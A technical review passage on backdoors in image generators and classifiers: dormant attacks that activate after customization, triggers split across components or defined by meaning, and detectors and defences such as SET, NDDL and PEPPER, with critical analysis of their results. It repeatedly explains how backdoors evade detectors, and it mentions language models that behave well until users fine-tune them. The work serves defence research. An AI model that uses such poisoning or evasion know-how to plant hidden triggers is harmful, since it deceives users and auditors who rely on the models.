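In the main tests, the publisher also knew which identifier, class name and caption the user would choose. When the user chose different ones, likeness to the protected subject rose from 0.24 to 0.78, leaving almost no protection. Liu and colleagues then trained a version on varied identifiers and captions, which lowered the score under the same conditions to 0.53. The score was 0.56 when the user had photographs of the subject that the publisher had never seen. Both scores are better than 0.78, but many of the pictures would probably still resemble the subject.

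The simulated users stopped after 50 training steps, so the results don't show whether longer training would remove the protection. A user can also avoid the protection by starting from a clean model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the technique. For example, a malicious publisher could make a model that inserts propaganda only when someone customizes it with photographs of a particular politician.

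### BadBone: a backdoor that needs customization and a trigger

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to do nothing until the victim customizes the model. It targets image classifiers customized through visual prompt learning. The "prompt" is a border of coloured pixels, rather than text, that the user adds to every picture. The user leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and searches for a border that makes it perform a new task, such as telling animals from vehicles.

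The attacker doesn't know which border the victim will find, so they imitate the victim by learning a border on similar pictures. They then train the classifier to choose the attacker's category when a picture has both the border and the trigger. The same training keeps the classifier accurate on pictures with only the border and on its original task. The attacker then repeats both steps with the altered classifier.

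Before customization, the classifier put 0.10 percent of pictures with the trigger in the attacker's category, the same share as a clean model. With 1,000 categories, that is about the share of test pictures that belonged there anyway. After the victim had learned a border, the trigger worked in about 99 percent of pictures.

One result in the dormancy test looks wrong. The altered ResNet50 classifier misclassified 24.16 percent of pictures with the trigger, exactly the same rate as the clean ResNet50, but about 28 percent of pictures without it. Covering part of a picture with a trigger shouldn't make a classifier more accurate, so the table may repeat the clean model's results by mistake. The 0.10 percent figure comes from the same table, so it needs an independent check.

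Yang and colleagues tested six published defences, and most of them failed. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, labelled all six altered classifiers as clean. MNTD, which trains other networks to recognize backdoored models, detected the two based on one architecture but mostly missed the other four. NAD and D-BR, which are designed to remove backdoors, didn't remove this one.

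CLP removed the backdoor, but Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because accuracy on the victim's task fell from 78 to 52 percent. That seems too harsh, since a clean classifier with a learned border scored 54 percent on the same task. CLP therefore mainly removed the extra accuracy that the attacker's training had added.

Yang and colleagues describe running the three detectors on classifiers that already had a learned border, when the backdoor was active. Dormancy therefore can't explain why the detectors failed, and scanning later with the same tools wouldn't have helped. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* nevertheless attributes the failures to timing, on the grounds that a scan before customization finds only normal behaviour, and Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation.

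The attacker must also have a rough idea of the victim's task, and the victim must follow the publisher's advice on matching the classifier's old categories to the new ones. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with pictures of faces and the victim's task involved animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79 percent of the time. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 11.5 percent, little better than guessing among ten categories, so the victim would have noticed.

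Yang and colleagues have not shown BadBone on an image generator. They suggest it should also work on CLIP's image encoder, but leave that to future work. Stable Diffusion, however, uses only CLIP's text encoder. The closest equivalent in image generation is textual inversion, which also leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new input, in this case a word vector. It is an open question whether an attacker could backdoor a denoiser in advance for a word vector that the victim hasn't learned yet. Help Net Security reports no known use of BadBone against deployed systems.

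### Backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning activates

Most people who customize image generators change the weights, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict the final model. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem for image classifiers. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of a model as different victims might, and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the backdoor into the model together with the task the victim is likely to want, and finally trains the model to stop responding to the trigger. This last step only suppresses the backdoor, and the victim's training on clean data brings it back.

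In a test on satellite pictures, the trigger worked 0.01 percent of the time before the victim's fine-tuning and 87 percent afterwards. Four earlier attacks reached at most 22 percent in the same test. In the main tests, including this one, the victim retrained the whole model. In a single test with LoRA, on a different task, the trigger worked 55 percent of the time.

Similar attacks exist for other kinds of model. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that does not respond to its trigger until the owner fine-tunes the model on harmless data. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes language models that behave well until users fine-tune them. Neither paper tests an image generator, but DreamBooth and LoRA also change a model's weights through training, so it is worth testing whether they could activate a backdoor in the same way.

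### What a test of the base model can miss

A clean test result on a base model applies only to the model before customization, so the customized model needs its own test. Preferably, the tester would compare it with a clean copy of the same base model customized in the same way, which would help separate the effects of a backdoor from those of the new training pictures.

Even this test covers only the kind of customization the tester tried. Jin and colleagues' backdoor worked when the victim trained on photographs of house numbers, but almost never on handwritten digits. Similarly, a tester who customized a PersGuard model with unprotected photographs would see normal pictures and have no reason to suspect that protected ones would give a different result.

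Further training can also partly restore a backdoor that a defence had weakened. Jin and colleagues removed some neurons from a fine-tuned classifier, which reduced the attack success rate from 87 to 20 percent but also made the classifier much less accurate. When they trained it on clean data to restore its accuracy, the attack success rate rose to 48 percent.

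## Can a backdoor be caught while the model is running?

In prompt-level detection, a program monitors the assembled model as it processes a prompt and checks whether the prompt is activating a backdoor. Which component contains the backdoor doesn't matter, nor does whether an attacker split it between two, because every component is present and the prompt contains the trigger. But the program has a chance to catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

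Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can use a white-box detector, which reads the model's internal values. A black-box detector needs only prompts and pictures, so a customer of an online image generator could use one too.

### What traces does a trigger leave?

A trigger may look out of place in the prompt, so one defence is to delete words that don't seem to belong. ONION does this for language models. Jiang and colleagues tried it on CBACT2I, their backdoor divided between a text encoder and a denoiser. At its most aggressive setting, ONION removed the trigger only 31 percent of the time when it was a lookalike letter and 26 percent when it was an ordinary word. It also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 26 to about 22.

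T2IShield, a white-box detector from 2024, looks for cross-attention maps that are too similar to one another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that a trigger absorbs the attention patterns of the other words, so their maps become more alike. One version of T2IShield, FTT, measures the similarity with a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and compares the result with a threshold. The other, CDA, uses covariance matrices to capture finer relations between the maps and a statistical classifier to make the decision.

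UFID, a black-box detector, generates pictures from slightly altered versions of the prompt and compares them all with one another. Altering a harmless prompt normally changes the picture, but a triggered prompt may keep producing nearly the same one. This method takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues used 15 variations per prompt, so they had to generate 45,000 pictures to check 3,000 prompts.

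NaviT2I masks one word at a time and measures how much the neurons' activations change in the early steps of generation. It adjusts for the change in meaning, since removing "cat" should affect the activations more than removing "the". A word whose effect differs greatly from that of the others is a suspected trigger. Longer prompts require more computation, but each run can stop early.

### Fixed images are easier to catch than styles

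Jiang and colleagues tested T2IShield and UFID on 3,000 prompts, of which 60 contained a trigger. For comparison they included both versions of *Rickrolling the Artist*, the text encoder attack that replaces either the whole prompt or a single attribute. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | CBACT2I, fixed image | Rickrolling, whole prompt | CBACT2I, style | Rickrolling, attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
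| T2IShield, FTT | 97.5% | 97.6% | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| T2IShield, CDA | 93.6% | 95.2% | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| UFID | 87.2% | 88.5% | 16.5% | 17.0% |

The two attacks score almost the same when their targets are comparable, even though only CBACT2I splits its backdoor between components. The kind of target therefore explains the misses, and splitting the backdoor made little difference to these detectors.

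Jiang and colleagues give a convincing reason, which is that all three methods assume the trigger affects the whole picture. If the trigger produces a fixed cartoon, the user's other words no longer matter, so the attention maps lose their usual differences and variations of the prompt produce the same cartoon. If the trigger instead turns a lake with a boat into a Van Gogh painting of the same scene, "lake" and "boat" still influence separate parts of the picture, and variations of the prompt still produce different pictures.

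With 60 triggered prompts, FTT's F1 score of 97.5 percent corresponds to catching 59 and raising 2 false alarms. Its score of 14.3 percent could mean catching 5 with 5 false alarms, or 10 with 70. Either way, it missed at least five-sixths of the triggered prompts.

This is a serious weakness because users are also less likely to notice the subtler targets. Inserted advertising and bias leave most of the picture intact too, so the same detectors might miss them, but Jiang and colleagues didn't report detection scores for either.

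### Disturbing the model to expose a trigger

Li and colleagues built a white-box detector called SET, which deliberately disturbs the model and measures its response. SET multiplies the cross-attention scores, S, by a number λ before the softmax turns them into weights, so the output becomes

softmax(λS) · V

where V is the matrix of values from the text embeddings. With λ equal to one, the model works normally. A smaller λ spreads attention more evenly between words, and a larger one concentrates it on the words that already had the highest scores. SET measures how far each setting moves the output from normal.

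A case with two words, which Li and colleagues work through, shows why a backdoor could change this response. If the words have scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂, the output changes with λ at the rate

p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

when λ is one. Suppose the values differ by 1. If the scores also differ by 1, the rate is about 0.20. If they differ by 5, the first word already has more than 99 percent of the attention, and the rate is only about 0.03. A trigger that dominates attention could therefore make the output less sensitive to small changes in λ, while one that changes the values could make it more sensitive.

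Li and colleagues therefore run 1,000 harmless prompts through the suspect model to learn the normal range of responses, and flag anything outside it. This way, they don't have to assume that triggered prompts respond more strongly or more weakly. Their mathematical argument for this method applies only near λ = 1, whereas SET uses values from 0.2 to 20. The argument also assumes that triggered and harmless prompts have different average sensitivities, so the evidence that SET works has to come from experiments.

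They tested SET on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1,000 prompts per attack, half of them containing a trigger. Besides accuracy, they report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50 percent on both measures.

| Attack | SET's AUROC | SET's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 99.6% | 97.9% |
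| VillanDiffusion, which trains the denoiser | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure | 92.9% | 64.9% |

SET averaged an AUROC of 95.1 percent, compared with 86.0 percent for the best older detector, DAA, which tracks how attention to the prompt's end token changes over time. On IBA, though, SET misclassified about 350 of 1,000 prompts. Its scores ranked triggered prompts above harmless ones quite reliably, but the cut-off between them was in the wrong place. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts for correcting the cut-off.

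Some older detectors did much worse than guessing on IBA. CDA's AUROC was 5.5 percent, which means it almost always rated harmless prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its scores would have made it a good detector of IBA but useless against *Rickrolling the Artist*, on which its AUROC was 99.9 percent. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell whether to reverse the scores.

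SET is also hard to rely on because its performance depends heavily on the number of harmless prompts used to train it. Its average AUROC was 95.1 percent with 1,000 prompts, but 61.8 percent with 800 and 44.5 percent, worse than guessing, with 1,200. Li and colleagues suggest that additional prompts can make the normal range too wide. They found the best number by testing against known attacks, which a user with an unknown backdoor can't do.

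### Learning how a picture normally develops

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) introduces NDDL, a white-box detector that does not interfere with image generation. At each step, it summarizes the attention weights, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise in a short list of numbers, such as how widely attention is spread across words and how quickly the picture is changing. A small network, trained only on harmless prompts, then predicts how those numbers will change by the next step.

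NDDL scores a prompt by the size of the prediction errors. It averages the errors over short windows of steps and uses the worst window, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in an average over the whole process. An alarm follows if the score exceeds

μ + mσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for harmless prompts, and m sets how cautious the detector is.

A bound in the paper shows what such a detector can guarantee. Suppose the network's error on normal steps is at most η, and the backdoor disturbs a step by an amount δ. The error on that step is then at least δ − η. A harmless step can have an error as large as η, so the two are certain to be distinguishable only if

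δ > 2η

The detector may still catch a backdoor that disturbs the process less than this, but it isn't guaranteed to. An attacker who knew about the detector could train the backdoor to keep δ small.

NDDL's three kinds of measurement worked much better together than alone. In a test on BadT2I with equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts, each kind alone was 59 to 64 percent accurate, while all three together were 99 percent accurate. For NDDL, the middle third of the generation process was the most informative and the early steps were the least, whereas SET worked best on the first five steps. Both findings can be right because the two detectors measure different things, so no single stage of generation is best for detecting every trace.

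In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose TNC-Detect for auditors who can't see a company's model. The company gives the auditor the noise predictions from each generation and from 500 clean prompts. The auditor looks for unusually large jumps between predictions at adjacent steps. Wang and colleagues report average accuracy 11 percent higher than existing detectors', with negligible extra computation. The method requires the company to hand over honest records.

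None of these methods has an obvious cost advantage in every setting. The accounts of SET and NDDL contain no running times, so the amount of work has to serve as a rough guide:

| Detector | What it needs to read | Work for each prompt | Preparation for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention maps | One ordinary generation | A threshold or a trained classifier |
| UFID | Pictures | About 15 extra pictures | Clean prompts to set a threshold |
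| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | A short run for each word | Clean prompts to set a threshold |
| SET | Attention outputs, which it must also be able to alter | Five early steps, repeated for five values of λ | 1,000 clean prompts |
| NDDL | Attention, unfinished pictures and noise | One ordinary generation | Clean prompts and a small trained network |
| TNC-Detect | Noise predictions | One ordinary generation | 500 clean prompts |

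This preparation is a bigger burden for customized models than for complete ones. SET and NDDL learn what is normal for one model. Adding an adapter or replacing the denoiser changes that normal behaviour, so the user probably has to prepare the detector again. A user who tries ten adapters in an evening is unlikely to run 1,000 clean prompts for each.

### Do the newer detectors close the gap?

NDDL has encouraging results on MasqLoRA, the attack that hides a backdoor in a useful LoRA adapter. The test used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts on each of two models. STEDF in this table is a detector from the *STEDiff* paper.

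| Detector | Accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Accuracy on SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| T2IShield | 81.3% | 86.8% |
| NaviT2I | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| STEDF | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| NDDL | 98.2% | 98.1% |

The trigger in this test was an adjective before "car", so the hardest harmless prompts to classify would be those that mention a car with a different adjective or none. The researchers took their harmless prompts from a general collection, which probably contains few of these. A high score therefore shows that NDDL can distinguish triggered prompts from typical harmless ones, but it is weaker evidence that NDDL can distinguish them from harmless prompts that mention a car.

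It is still unclear how well SET and NDDL detect backdoors that target a style, because their tests don't separate results by kind of target and don't include CBACT2I. NDDL scored 98.2 percent on *Rickrolling the Artist*, but its paper doesn't say whether the backdoor replaced the whole prompt or changed one attribute. That difference changed the older detectors' F1 scores by about 80 points. NDDL might do better on styles because it doesn't require the target to dominate the image. Running it on the style version of CBACT2I would be a simple and valuable test.

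#### Triggers defined by meaning

A backdoor can be triggered by the meaning of a prompt instead of particular words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemBD, which can be activated by any wording of a scene with a certain subject, action, object and setting. The attack edits the denoiser's cross-attention matrices so that many paraphrases of the scene produce the keys and values of the attacker's target, while the model responds normally to incomplete descriptions.

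This works because the denoiser receives text embeddings instead of words. If two descriptions have embeddings no more than ε apart, their keys differ by at most ε times the size of the key matrix, and their values by at most ε times the size of the value matrix. Close paraphrases therefore have similar effects, including on a backdoor.

SemBD evades each of the older detectors for a different reason. No single word activates it, so NaviT2I has no clear outlier to find. Its targets contain several objects, which spreads attention across the prompt and weakens the trace that T2IShield relies on. Its pictures are also more varied, which makes UFID less effective. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100 percent and say that detection rates for these three methods fell as low as 2 to 25.8 percent.

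This stealth limits how many users will trigger the backdoor, because the victim has to describe the whole scene. The published tests of SET and NDDL don't include SemBD. The closest evidence is SET's performance on IBA, but IBA's trigger is a sentence structure, not a meaning like SemBD's.

#### Models with transformer denoisers

NDDL also worked on two models whose denoisers are transformers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, its accuracy against *Rickrolling the Artist* was 91.2 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for NaviT2I and 42.2 percent for UFID. On PixArt-α, the figures were 92.3, 85.5 and 52.5 percent. These are the only detection results here for transformers, and NDDL's accuracy was lower than the 97 to 98 percent it reached against the same attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

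None of these tests used FLUX, the transformer-based family that accounted for most of the adapters collected by Africa and colleagues. SET would need redesigning for such models because it takes measurements from particular layers of a U-Net.

### Why two papers can disagree about one detector

Li and colleagues and the researchers behind NDDL tested some of the same detectors on the same attacks, always with equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts. Their accuracy figures agree closely in some cases and not at all in others:

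| Detector and attack | Test for SET (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Test for NDDL (Stable Diffusion 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I on Rickrolling | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 61.2% | 94.8% |
| T2IShield on Rickrolling | 85.7% (FTT), 98.4% (CDA) | 85.5% |
| T2IShield on EvilEdit | 42.4% (FTT), 49.7% (CDA) | 85.3% |
| UFID on Rickrolling | 50.1% | 62.0% |
| UFID on EvilEdit | 51.8% | 62.5% |

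The two versions of Stable Diffusion are probably too similar to explain the differences on EvilEdit. The prompts differ more, since Li and colleagues used photo captions and the NDDL test used prompts that people had typed into an image generator.

EvilEdit's success can depend on the prompt. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the attack succeeded every time when the prompt was a short phrase such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger. When they added the trigger to a full caption about something else, the success rate fell to between 0 and 5 percent. They suggest that the other words compete with the trigger for attention. The attack might succeed more often with captions in which the trigger is the main subject.

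This creates a problem for detection tests. Li and colleagues labelled a prompt as triggered if it contained the trigger, whether or not the target appeared. If EvilEdit often failed on their captions, some of the detectors' supposed misses were ordinary pictures with nothing to detect. Future tests should report how often the attack worked on the same prompts, and score the detectors separately on the prompts where it did.

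### How many alarms would be false?

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests in which half the prompts were triggered. In real use, triggers would be much rarer, and a larger share of the alarms would be false. If p is the share of prompts with a trigger, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

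A detector that catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones is 97.5 percent accurate on 1,000 prompts of each kind, and 95 percent of its alarms are correct. The same detector had a precision of only 29 percent and an F1 of 0.45 in the earlier example because just 60 of the 3,000 prompts were triggered (p = 0.02). For at least 90 percent of its alarms to be correct in that example, it could wrongly flag at most six of the 2,940 harmless prompts.

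NDDL's 98.2 percent accuracy on MasqLoRA would also look less impressive under these conditions. If it is equally accurate on harmless and triggered prompts, it would catch 59 of the 60 triggered prompts but raise about 53 false alarms, for a precision of 53 percent. At its lower accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it would catch about 55 and raise about 259 false alarms, for a precision of 17 percent.

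A defender can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more of the subtle backdoors. If the scores of harmless prompts followed a normal distribution, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean would flag about 67 of the 2,940 harmless prompts, and one three standard deviations above would flag about four. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, and Wang and colleagues found that a simple threshold of three standard deviations wasn't robust for their noise measurements.

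Collecting alarms over time could help more than adjusting the threshold. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts and 100 of them contain the trigger. With its accuracy on MasqLoRA, NDDL would raise about 98 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones, so any single alarm would probably be false. But the correct alarms would all involve the same phrase, while the false ones would probably be scattered across many different phrases.

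NDDL can help find that phrase. It replaces each word in a suspicious prompt with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "some", and checks whether the score drops. For triggers of several words, it identified the complete trigger in 98.5 percent of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This takes considerable computation, since a ten-word prompt with nine substitutes per word requires 90 more runs, but a service would only have to do it for flagged prompts.

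### Rewriting every prompt

PEPPER, the method by Chew and colleagues, avoids false alarms by treating every prompt as suspicious and having a language model rewrite it before the image generator receives it. The new prompt should use words with different meanings and add a few details, but still produce a similar picture. In one example, a request for a bathroom sink with a large mirror became one for a porcelain washbasin topped with a glass panel.

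Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't change a prompt enough to disable a backdoor. When Chew and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or asked for a simple paraphrase, an EvilEdit backdoor still worked in 99 to 100 percent of cases, because similar phrases have similar embeddings. With PEPPER, it worked in at most 1 percent.

The results varied more between attacks than between the two prompt lengths. GPT-4o judged whether the target appeared, and each range covers two or three triggers:

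| Attack | Short prompts, no defence | Short prompts, PEPPER | Long prompts, no defence | Long prompts, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 94–99% | 0% | 52–59% | 0% |
| New-token backdoor | 100% | 0–1% | 42% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 0–21% | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| VillanDiffusion | 53–100% | 0–100% | 39–97% | 3–73% |

PEPPER's success against *Rickrolling the Artist* is less impressive than it looks, because the triggers were unusual characters. Almost any rewriting in ordinary letters would remove them, and so would a simple scan of the prompt. On long prompts, PEPPER cut the new-token backdoor's success rate from 42 percent to zero, which is a real improvement. EvilEdit, however, hardly worked on long prompts even without a defence.

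PEPPER failed on one VillanDiffusion backdoor whose trigger was an everyday drink. Its rewritten prompts described the same drink in other words, and the target still appeared in 73 percent of pictures from long prompts and all pictures from short ones. Evidently, a wide range of related descriptions could also trigger the backdoor. SemBD deliberately makes paraphrases work as triggers, so it would be a demanding test for PEPPER, but PEPPER hasn't been tested against it.

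Combining PEPPER with UFID stopped that backdoor, because UFID is good at recognizing targets that take over the whole picture. Chew and colleagues say the combination brought every success rate on short prompts to zero, which is true when GPT-4o is the judge. But CLIP still detected the target in up to 30 percent of pictures for one EvilEdit trigger.

PEPPER needs no access to the image generator's weights and adds only one language model request per prompt. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked nearly as well as GPT-4.1 on long prompts. However, the defence changes every user's pictures. For the *Rickrolling the Artist* models, PEPPER raised FID from 23.38 to 31.76 on long prompts and from 12.71 to 27.03 on short ones. Chew and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in style and composition rather than to pictures of the wrong thing, but someone who chose their words carefully may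 not want them.

Rewriting prompts causes a further problem for customized models, which often depend on one exact word. One trigger in the tests was a rare token of the kind DreamBooth users choose to represent their own subject. The language model apparently treated it as the name of a rifle and rewrote the prompt as a request for a photograph of sporting rifles. If the token had stood for a user's dog, PEPPER would have removed the dog from the prompt. A user could tell the language model to keep activation words unchanged, but an attacker could then use the activation word itself as the trigger.

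Rewriting the prompt also can't remove a trigger from a control picture, such as the logo in the ControlNet attack by Lapid and Dubin. UFID might catch that attack, since the target appears whatever the prompt is. But images made with a harmless control picture also resemble one another, because they share its layout, so UFID would need a new threshold to avoid flagging ordinary ControlNet use.

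## Can a component be checked or cleaned before use?

A detector that monitors the running model can't act until somebody uses the trigger, so it would be safer to examine each component before adding it. A sharing site would have to do this for hundreds of thousands of files without knowing any of the triggers. Several screening methods are fast enough for that, but their tests provide little evidence about well-hidden triggers in image adapters. Methods for removing a backdoor have better results, though they require the trigger or at least one prompt that sets it off.

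### Does the adapter change what a phrase means?

Lyu and colleagues, who devised the MasqLoRA attack, also propose auditing adapters with a method they call systematic semantic probing. The auditor pairs the adapter's main subject, such as "car", with phrases that people are likely to type, such as "cool car". The auditor then measures the similarity of each pair in the base model, first without the adapter and then with it loaded. A clean adapter should change the scores only slightly. If the score for one pair drops sharply, the adapter has given that phrase a new meaning.

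On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity fell sharply for a MasqLoRA trigger in both the text encoder and the denoiser, while a benign adapter stayed close to the base model. This was a favourable test, because MasqLoRA is trained to move the trigger's embedding away from "car". Lyu and colleagues tried the audit only on their own attack. A backdoor entirely in the denoiser wouldn't change the text embeddings, and many adapters don't modify the text encoder. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, only about half of the 13,224 adapters with detailed training records had changed it.

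The auditor also has to guess the words in the trigger. Checking 5,000 common words next to "car" takes 5,000 short runs of the text encoder, and checking every ordered pair of those words takes 25 million. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer common words to obscure symbols, but an attacker who sells access to a hidden function would want a word that is hard to guess.

Harmless adapters could also fail the audit. If someone published an adapter for a comic-book hero called the Iron Baker, it should change the meaning of "iron baker" a great deal, and the phrase's similarity to "baker" would drop. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often harmless adapters cause such drops, so an auditor would have to compare each drop with the adapter's description.

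### What can an adapter's weights show?

Some screening methods examine only the weights and need neither prompts nor pictures. They start with the correction BA that an adapter adds to a weight matrix and split it into simpler parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is called the singular value decomposition. Each part responds to inputs that point along its vector v by adding its vector u, scaled by its strength σ, to the layer's output. The strongest part comes first.

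Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, screen adapters for language models with five statistics:

- the strength of the strongest part, σ₁
- the overall size of the correction
- σ₁ as a share of all the strengths added together
- the entropy of the strengths, which is low when a few parts dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

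The method computes five numbers for each of four attention matrices in one layer, and a simple classifier turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score for the adapter. The reasoning is that a backdoor often connects a simple trigger to a simple response, so the weight changes that create it should be concentrated in a few strong parts.

For each of three families of language model, they trained the classifier on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned ones. It made no mistakes. But the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the training set, and the benign ones came from four of the eight datasets represented in the training set. Every adapter in the main test also had the same rank and changed the same layer, whereas adapters on a sharing site vary much more.

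The method raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but that sample is also too small to show that it would work at scale. The actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. On a site with 200,000 clean adapters, a rate of 1 percent would produce 2,000 false alarms.

Weak poisoning may also be harder to see. In one layer of a Llama model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for the attacker's target word among the 20 words that the strongest part favoured most. When the attacker had poisoned 5 percent of the training examples, the word ranked about fifth on average. At 1 percent, it usually wasn't on the list. The detector as a whole still caught the weakly poisoned test adapters, but the researchers assumed that the attacker wouldn't try to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector might escape it, and the researchers note that such an attacker could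 spread the backdoor over more parts.

#### Reading what an image adapter has learned

Africa and colleagues developed a method with a different purpose, to help platforms find image adapters made for producing child sexual abuse material without having to generate any of it. Since they couldn't train such adapters themselves, they trained harmless ones on subjects such as birds, textures and synthetic faces of different ages. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize an adapter's subject from the u₁ of each cross-attention layer.

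The method recognizes subjects very well, with an average AUROC of 97.6 percent on 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in seven categories. It distinguished adapters trained on the faces of adults, youths and children with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. Similar classifiers worked on SDXL and FLUX, although each base model needed its own. The age classifier also made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age.

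Rescaling an adapter, storing it at lower precision, or adding moderate noise to its weights hardly affected the result. Africa and colleagues found two other ways to evade the method, both moderately effective, but withheld the details.

They also ran a small test with hidden triggers. In 60 adapters, the age of the faces depended on a rare trigger word, and extra training pictures preserved the model's ordinary behaviour. Another 60 adapters learned age without a hidden trigger. For the backdoored group, the AUROC for recovering the hidden age averaged 83 percent, with 96 percent for children and 68 percent for youths. The result for youths is weak, since the chance level for AUROC is 50 percent. The paper instead uses 33 percent, which is the chance level for accuracy with three categories.

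The classifier also separated the backdoored group from the open group perfectly, but this does not show that it can detect backdoors in general, because the two groups were also trained differently. The test included no DreamBooth adapters without backdoors, which people can train the same way as the backdoored ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the training method rather than concealment.

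#### What remains unknown about hidden triggers

Africa and colleagues' method can find only the subjects it has been given examples of. When they left a category out of training and looked for unusual adapters, the AUROC was 96 percent for textures but 49 percent for age, no better than guessing. A platform could therefore build a detector for one company's logo, but it couldn't expect that detector to find another's.

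A hidden function could also be too weak to appear in u₁. Suppose an adapter's advertised function has strength τ₁, its hidden function has strength τ₂, and the two use unrelated inputs and outputs. If τ₁ is larger than τ₂, u₁ describes only the advertised function, because the decomposition puts the stronger function first. Real adapters don't separate their functions this cleanly. When Africa and colleagues mixed a few faces into the training pictures of otherwise unrelated adapters, they could detect faces that made up 5 to 10 percent of the mix, with an AUROC of 80 to 88 percent.

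MasqLoRA would be a harder test. Its text encoder correction makes the trigger mean "cat", and the base model can already draw cats, so the correction to the denoiser may contain little information about them, even though MasqLoRA trains on pictures of cats. Africa and colleagues didn't test their method on text encoders, which they leave to future work.

The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues may have the opposite problem with image adapters and raise too many false alarms. It treats a concentrated correction as a warning sign, but Africa and colleagues describe a benign adapter for one subject in much the same way, as a single cue that adds a single direction to the output. An adapter for one cartoon character might therefore look suspicious just because it does one thing. Settling this would require testing the detector on both benign and backdoored image adapters, including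 some with triggers made of ordinary words.

### Can a test find an altered encoder or denoiser?

Some published methods test a complete diffusion model without waiting for a suspicious prompt. TERD and Diff-Cleanse, for example, try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, then use it to detect or remove the backdoor (Wang and colleagues, *Backdoor Sentinel*). Such methods are for models that generate pictures without a prompt, where the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) says that they work poorly when the trigger is in the text.

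Testing an encoder or denoiser by looking at pictures has a more basic problem when the backdoor is split between the two, as in CBACT2I, the attack by Jiang and colleagues. The backdoor should stay dormant when either component is paired with a clean version of the other, so generating more pictures wouldn't help, even with the correct trigger.

A tester can avoid this problem by comparing the component with a trusted original, which doesn't require looking at pictures. This is easiest when the publisher describes the component as an unmodified copy. The tester can then compare the two files' hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents, and reject the copy if the hashes differ. A customized component always differs from the original, so the tester has to find out whether a difference serves the advertised purpose.

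#### Comparing encoders

One way to check for CBACT2I's altered encoder is to look for the mark, the fixed vector that signals the trigger to the denoiser. A tester could put a candidate word in the middle of several unrelated prompts and run them through both the suspect encoder and the original. In an unaltered encoder, the vectors from that word onwards reflect the words before it, so they vary from prompt to prompt, whereas the mark stays the same. A vector that varies in the original encoder but stays almost constant in the suspect one would be a strong warning sign, even though the backdoor is dormant.

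This test follows from the attack's training objective and still needs to be tried on real encoders. It can find a trigger only if that trigger is among the candidates tested. Trying every entry in the encoder's dictionary once is practical, since there are only tens of thousands of entries and the test generates no pictures. A trigger that combines several entries could escape this search.

#### Comparing denoisers

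CBACT2I's altered denoiser is harder to check. Without the mark, it behaves almost like a clean one, so comparing the two on ordinary prompts should reveal little difference. The tester could search for unusual embeddings instead of words, as methods for noise triggers search for patterns in the noise. But the search would cover hundreds of continuous values, and the tester wouldn't know what target to look for.

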